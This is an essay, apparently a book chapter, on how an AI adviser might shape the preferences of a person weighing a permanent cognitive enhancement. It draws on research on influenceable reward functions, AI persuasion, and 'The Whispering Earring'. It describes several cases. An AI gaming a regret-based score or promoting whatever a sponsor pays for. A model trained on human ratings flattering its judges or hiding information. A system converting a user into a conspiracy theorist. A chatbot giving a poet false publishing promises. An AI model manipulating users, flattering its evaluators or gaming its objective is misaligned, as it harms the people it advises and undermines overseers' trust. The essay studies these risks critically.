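Mara's adviser would have only the hundred recipients to learn from, and the more closely it matched them to her, the fewer it could use. If half of them were women, half of those women were married, and half of those marriages were happy, about 12 recipients would resemble Mara in all three ways. If six of those 12 marriages had survived, the usual 95% confidence interval for the survival rate would run from about 21% to 79%.

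Running more simulations would not help. If 970 of 1,000 simulated Maras approved of the procedure, their approvals would not be independent evidence, because all the simulations would depend on the same assumptions about how enhancement changes people. If those assumptions were wrong, most of the simulations would be wrong too.

Suppose, though, that the simulation perfectly predicts what enhanced Mara would say, and that she would say she was delighted. P3 applies to the simulated Mara as much as to the real recipients, because she also speaks from the later standpoint. For example, a perfect simulation of someone who had taken the self-approving pill would recommend the pill.

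Talking to a simulation of her enhanced self might still make the change feel less alien to Mara. Register and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people more easily endorse a future self who feels close to them. But in the 2024 experiment, users felt more similar to their future selves after a single conversation with a character that software had made up. Mara should therefore not treat feeling closer to the enhanced woman as evidence that they share values. Villiger also doubts that a simulation would make the change feel more familiar than a real person who was once like her and has had the experience. Mara can meet such people, and they can tell her what happened to them.

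The simulated Mara would be most useful if she gave reasons that present Mara could follow. Mara could then judge them for herself, and it would not matter that they came from a simulation.

The adviser could also look for futures in which Mara would regret the procedure. On the earlier assumption that a harmful procedure would replace her values, approval from an accurate simulation would multiply the odds that the procedure was good by only 1.03, whereas regret would divide them by 2.5. If enhanced Mara would regret the procedure even with her new values, present Mara would have a good reason to decline it. The designers of the future-self avatars left such futures out, so she would have to ask for them.

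## When an AI adviser shapes the preferences it serves

An adviser that talks to Mara for weeks may change what she wants as well as tell her what to expect. How it changes her will depend partly on how its developers measure success. One obvious measure is regret. The developers could write to users a year after a big decision, ask whether they should have chosen differently, and train the system to give advice that people rarely regret.

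Scoring the adviser by regret would work well for restaurants, but it would help little with Mara, who would be content with either option. If 97% of recipients and 97% of people who declined the procedure had no regrets, the adviser would score equally well for either recommendation, so it could push whichever option the clinic paid it to promote. The adviser could also reduce regret without improving its advice. It might recommend the self-approving pill to people who had chosen badly, or send them a message every Sunday saying they had chosen well.

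Suppose the developers instead measure how much people value the lives they end up with. The adviser would then recommend the procedure, because enhanced Mara would value her life at 90 and Mara values her present life at 60. It would ignore that she now values the enhanced life at only 40. Such an adviser favors whatever makes people satisfied, and changing someone's standards may be easier than improving her life.

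If the developers use Mara's present preferences, the adviser will recommend staying, even if the enhanced life would be wonderful for the woman living it. If they require approval from both her present and her enhanced standpoints, neither option passes, and the adviser will favour whichever life she already has.

### The Whispering Earring

Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring", first posted as *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), describes an adviser with a perfect record. The earring first tells its wearer that it would be better for her to take it off. If she ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion. It then advises her about major decisions, later about breakfast, and eventually about individual muscle movements. Its only aim is her happiness, and most wearers become rich, popular people with large families. An old book lists 274 wearers, none of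 whom regretted following its advice. But the priests who prepared their bodies for burial noticed that the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with reasoning, had wasted away.

The story shows that people can be free of regret and still have lost something that most of us would want to know about beforehand. It also shows that whether we find regret can depend on which decision we ask about. According to the book, everyone who disobeyed the earring regretted it. Every long-term wearer had disobeyed its first piece of advice, to take it off. Taken literally, then, the book implies that they all regretted keeping it on, even though they regretted nothing they later did on its advice. The clinic could get a similarly misleading result if it asked recipients about their decisions since the procedure instead of the procedure itself.

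The story does not show that advice aimed at happiness usually damages people, because Alexander chose to include the wasted brains. One early reader complained that they made the earring too obviously villainous. A LessWrong essay, *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, defends the earring. It argues that if the wearer still leads a coherent life after her neocortex has gone, her memories and plans must be somewhere, and it suggests that the earring has become a continuation of her. On this reading, the opening warning is a form of informed consent. Another forum user objected that the earring is not a copy of the wearer, since it makes better decisions than she would have made. Alexander replied to an untroubled reader by asking whether they would swallow a worm that ate their brain, took over their goals and lived much the same life, only better.

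Mara's procedure would improve her thinking but might replace her goals. The earring takes over the wearer's thinking while leaving her goals intact, so the story is a better warning about relying on an adviser than about enhancement. One reader proposed wearing the earring for a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month if it ever gave advice without a plausible rationale. Mara could sensibly use an AI adviser on similar terms.

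### A model of changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn the problem of what an adviser should aim at into mathematics. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes actions, the world moves from one state to another, and a single reward function scores each step. In their version, the person's way of scoring the steps can change too. It has five parts:

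- **S**, the possible states of the world.
- **Θ**, the person's possible "cognitive states", which include anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- **A**, the actions the system can take.
- **T**, the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action.
- **R_θ**, a reward function for each cognitive state θ.

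Because T covers cognitive states, the system's actions can change how the person will score everything that follows. Carroll and colleagues say the system influences her if her reward functions develop differently than they would have if it had taken no action. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best by every reward function she could come to have.

Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. At first he would score this at −100. Once he believes the theories, he scores each further dose at 100. Suppose the system maximises "real-time reward", which scores each step t, up to a horizon H, by the values Bob has at that step:

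R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … + R_θ_H₋₁(step H − 1)

From the third step onwards, the later scores outweigh the first one, so the system should convert Bob. If it maximises "final reward", which scores every step by the values he ends up with, converting him is worthwhile immediately, because the converted Bob also approves of the first dose.

How far ahead the system looks can therefore change its advice. Suppose that each ordinary year is worth 60 to Mara and each enhanced year 90, except that the first year after the procedure is worth nothing because of the divorce. Over two years, staying is worth 120 and the procedure 90. Over ten years, staying is worth 600 and the procedure 810. An adviser that maximised real-time reward would tell her to stay if its developers measured her satisfaction over two years, and to have the procedure if they measured it over ten. A short horizon is not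 a general solution, though. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which pleases people at once but makes them trust the website less later. A system with a short horizon will keep serving it.

They compare eight objectives. Using Mara's figures, and assuming again that both sets of values share one scale, the results are roughly these:

| Objective | Whose values count | Advice to Mara |
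|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Have the procedure, over a long enough period |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Have the procedure |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Stay |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the adviser | Depends on what she would have done anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, but the adviser may not alter how they develop | Nothing that would affect whether she goes |
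| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Whatever she would like best at the next step |
| Privileged reward | Those that somebody has declared correct | Depends on who decides |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may do worse than if the adviser did nothing | Stay, if she would otherwise have stayed |

The natural-shifts objective can still lead the adviser to encourage the procedure for what seems a poor reason, though it looks like a way to keep the adviser from biasing Mara's choice. Suppose she would have gone to the clinic without any advice with probability p. Weighting her two sets of values by that probability makes the procedure worth 40 + 50p and staying worth 60 − 50p, so the adviser will recommend the procedure if p is above 0.2. A one-in-four chance that she would have gone anyway would be enough for it to encourage her.

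Initial reward favours staying in Mara's case, but it can favour change in others. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his AI assistant encourages him, he will become one and hate it. A system that maximised his initial reward would encourage him anyway, and would keep encouraging him after he became miserable. Similarly, if Mara wanted to solve her number theory problem so badly that she now valued the enhanced life at 70, such an adviser would send her to the clinic even if she would value that life at 5 once enhanced.

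ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, permits influence only when the outcome is at least as good as if the system had done nothing, judged by every reward function the person could come to have. Among the permitted options, it chooses one that no other option beats on all of those reward functions. If Mara were already on her way to a clinic whose version of the procedure caused permanent headaches, the adviser could send her to the better clinic, because that clinic is better by both her present and her enhanced values. But the adviser could not help her choose between the better clinic and going home.

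Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious, sometimes so cautious that the only acceptable system is one that does nothing. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but do not show how often it would. The examples also assume that the system already knows how people's values will change, so better forecasts would not remove the difficulty.

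The numbers alone may not determine the right objective. A woman in a cult might now value staying at 60 and leaving at 40. If she left, she would value her new life at 90 and the cult at 10. Her figures are the same as Mara's, yet most people would want an adviser to help her leave, because they would say the cult had distorted her present values. The table doesn't show this distortion. Developers would have to judge which changes of value are legitimate before they could train an adviser to treat the two women differently.

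Some current training methods already lean towards final reward. Developers train many language models on how people judge the models' answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model can then succeed by flattering the judges or hiding information from them, even if nobody intends it to.

### Judging how values change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think developers should focus less on satisfying preferences and more on how AI systems shape them over time. They argue that preferences have several layers, from passing wants to goals, personal commitments and general values, and that people partly construct them through interaction. They want changes in a person's values to be coherent, well informed and endorsed by her on reflection, and to leave her more capable under uncertainty. They also want limits on manipulation.

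The idea of layers is useful in Mara's case. On a bad evening, she may want the procedure because Jonas has forgotten her birthday. She might also want it because she has a lifelong ambition to understand more mathematics. An adviser that asked only what she wanted could hear the same answer in either case, so it should find out which layer the wish belongs to before it helps her act on it.

The requirement that Mara endorse the change on reflection is harder to apply, because someone has to decide whether she should reflect before or after the change. Enhanced Mara would reflect at great length and endorse the result, so the requirement protects present Mara only if she reflects beforehand.

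### How far AI can move people

The best evidence on persuasion gives Mara little reason to think she is too sensible for a chatbot to change her mind about her marriage, though that evidence comes from other topics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

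The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had an average of eight hours of paid preparation, and earned bonuses for doing well. They moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the human persuaders did, or about 13 points further than the neutral chat. If Mara began at 45 on a scale of willingness to have the procedure, a 13-point shift would take her to 58.

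In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters trained against the AI that had beaten them but still lost to it by 4.1 points. The AI's advantage over them disappeared when the researchers made it write about as much and as slowly as a debater. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. This suggests the AI won mainly by supplying more information more quickly. In the final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

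These systems had instructions to persuade, which an honest adviser would not have. A person's opinion of a policy is also probably easier to change than her feelings about her husband. Even so, the result is a reason to worry that if Jonas argues against the procedure and an AI argues for it, he might lose because he types slowly.

Persuasion in an experiment also differs from following advice at home. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice if the AI justified it badly. So people consider the reasons they are given, which is encouraging if they can tell good reasons from bad ones.

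In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied which reasons people like. They measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK, then showed each of them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser appealed to the participant's values and recommended the option those values favoured. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite. For example, the third adviser might tell someone who cared more about friendship than achievement to skip a friend's birthday party, because a good friend avoids overextending herself.

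Participants chose this third adviser 40% of the time when asked whom they would consult, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched them in both respects and 29% for the remaining one. The preference did not carry over to new tasks where the advisers would have a definite role. Participants were also warier when the AI had more control, rejecting all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting one, 27% about letting one draft a message, and 38% about letting one act for them.

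The study recorded which advisers people picked but did not test whether they followed the advice. The preference for disagreement could be healthy, since a friend who shares your values and still disagrees with you is worth listening to. But it also suggests that an adviser could effectively sell Mara the procedure by telling her that a more intelligent wife would understand Jonas better. That claim appeals to a value she holds, but this does not make it true, so she should check it against what happened to the recipients' marriages.

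*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) is about how AI makes some futures look attainable before a person has chosen anything. The paper begins with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. He later took more than five hundred pages of chat records to the company's office to demand an explanation.

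His case mostly involved false information, and an accurate chatbot would have spared him the journey. Ji's more general worry applies to accurate chatbots too. A system that presents a life-changing choice as a ranked list of scored options can make it look as if only ordinary uncertainty remains. If the adviser told Mara she had an 83% chance of satisfaction, she might forget that the figure came from people whose standards had changed. Ji offers a philosophical argument but no experiment, so it is unclear how often this happens.

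None of this research tests decisions about enhancement. It shows that AI can change opinions and some behaviour, and that people care about an adviser's reasons, but it does not show how much an adviser could influence someone like Mara.

### Disclosure and acceptable methods

The least demanding standard for Mara's adviser is disclosure. The adviser should tell her who pays for it, how its developers measure success, which of her values it bases a recommendation on, and how much it tends to change people's decisions. Suppose the clinic had randomly assigned undecided people to consult the adviser or not, and 60% of those who consulted it booked the procedure, compared with 40% of the others. If the adviser dissuaded nobody, a third of the bookings among those who consulted it came from people who would not otherwise have booked.

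Mara would want to know this, but she could not tell whether she was one of that third. Even if she knew that the adviser was persuasive, she would not know which of her opinions to take back. Disclosure would be most useful before the first conversation, when she could still decide to talk to someone else.

A stricter standard concerns the adviser's methods. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form. Someone may be happy to learn to love opera by listening to it but object to acquiring the same taste by hypnosis. Franklin and colleagues cite a draft of the EU's AI Act that would have banned subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. They also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative when it does not engage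 people's capacity for reflective choice.

Mara's adviser could therefore use only methods that she would accept both before and after its advice took effect. Suppose it waited until she was tired each evening to play her a recording of a happy recipient. Enhanced Mara might be grateful, but present Mara would object if she knew, so the adviser should not do it. She would probably accept being shown the recipients' letters, including the unhappy ones, both before and after.

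The first test matters more, because the adviser can influence the second. Mara should take it before the first conversation, because by the eve of the procedure a month of recordings might have made her fond of them. The second test still has some use, because Mara might agree to hear a one-sided case for the procedure and later discover that the adviser had left out something important. The second test should also cover the future in which she stays, because an adviser can frighten people out of a good choice.

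### An adviser that argues back

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers advisers that help people live by their own values. Such an adviser would keep separate models of the user as she is and as she would like to be, and give advice that brought the two closer together. If her stated values change, the adviser can hold her to the old ones or accept the new ones. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that always held her to the old values would ignore real changes of mind, while one that always accepted the new values would accept every excuse.

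Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian who tells her adviser that she no longer objects to eating meat. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may just want a steak. Lang recommends "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user question each other and both have to give reasons. The adviser should ask for more explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated, but it cannot veto the change.

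This would help Mara before the procedure. Suppose she had always told the adviser that her marriage came first, and then said that marriage was overrated. The adviser could ask when and why she had changed her mind. If she said that Jonas had been lying to her for years, the change would make sense. If it had begun on the day the clinic offered her an appointment, she might be talking herself into it.

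Co-reasoning helps less with the main decision. Lang's method is meant to detect whether someone's values have really changed, but Mara has to decide whether to change hers. After the procedure, enhanced Mara could truthfully tell the adviser that her values had changed and explain how. Lang allows that transformative experiences can justify a radical revision, so the adviser would presumably update its model and serve her new values from then on. That would be right, since it would be advising enhanced Mara about her own life, but it would not show that the adviser should have sent her to the clinic.

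Enhanced Mara would also be unusually hard to question. An adviser that accepts whatever its user can justify will tend to favour users who argue well, and she would argue better than anyone who had consulted it before. Its questions are therefore more useful before the enhancement, while she still has the kind of mind they were designed for.

### Waiting and talking to people

Because the procedure is permanent, the adviser could also ask Mara to wait. A month's delay would shorten a forty-year enhanced life by about 0.2%, and she would find out whether her enthusiasm survived a month without the adviser. She should write down her reasons at the start and stop consulting it, because more conversation would give it more time to influence her. If she could still defend those reasons at the end, she would have better grounds to trust them. The delay should apply to anyone who wanted the procedure,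 however good their reasons seemed, so that the adviser could not use it selectively to wear people down.

Mara should spend some of that month talking to people. A recipient's former husband and an old friend of Mara's would know things that were not in the adviser's data, and neither could answer a doubt with 300 words within a second of her raising it. People have their own interests, but Mara can allow for those more easily than for a training objective she has never seen.

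The adviser could help by preparing both sides of the discussion. It could give Jonas the strongest evidence against the procedure and keep its own replies as short as his. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that shorter, slower replies would remove much of an AI's advantage, though a short message can still mislead.

### Saying nothing

An adviser can influence Mara even if it doesn't recommend anything. The developers may still prefer that it make no recommendation, and instead answer factual questions, help her think, and leave the decision to her. This seems respectful, and it would prevent the crudest sales pitches.

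One reason is that she will draw conclusions from its silence. Suppose she thinks the procedure is equally likely to be good or bad for her, and expects the adviser to warn her 90% of the time if it would be bad and never if it would be good. If no warning comes, she should lower the chance that it would be bad from 50% to about 9%. The adviser's silence would strongly encourage her to go ahead. To prevent this, the adviser has to tell her in advance that it never gives a verdict on such choices, and then keep to that policy even if she asks for one.

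The facts the adviser supplies will influence Mara too. It has to mention either the 97 contented recipients or the broken marriages first, and she may not read to the end. Lang notes that information can rarely, if ever, be conveyed without bias, and suggests that advisers should by default stick to factual claims and state them in the least biasing way they can. Even asking Mara which life she prefers might affect her answer. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people's preferences varied with whether researchers asked them to choose, rate or price the options. If the adviser leaves her undecided, she will probably stay as she is, because she would have to make an appointment to change.

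Silence is still less intrusive than a sales campaign. A doctor who declines to say whether a patient should have children influences him much less than one who calls every night to urge him to have them. But a silent adviser also withholds anything useful it knows. If the adviser had found that enhanced Mara would value her new life at only 30 and her old one at 50, it should have told her that the procedure looked like a mistake by both her current values and her enhanced ones.

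With the original figures, the adviser could tell Mara that she should stay if she goes by her present values and accept if she goes by the values she would have afterwards. It could add that it has no evidence about how much each set of values should count. This is not perfectly neutral, because presenting the two verdicts together may suggest that they deserve equal weight, which Agar would deny. But Mara could at least see that assumption and reject it.
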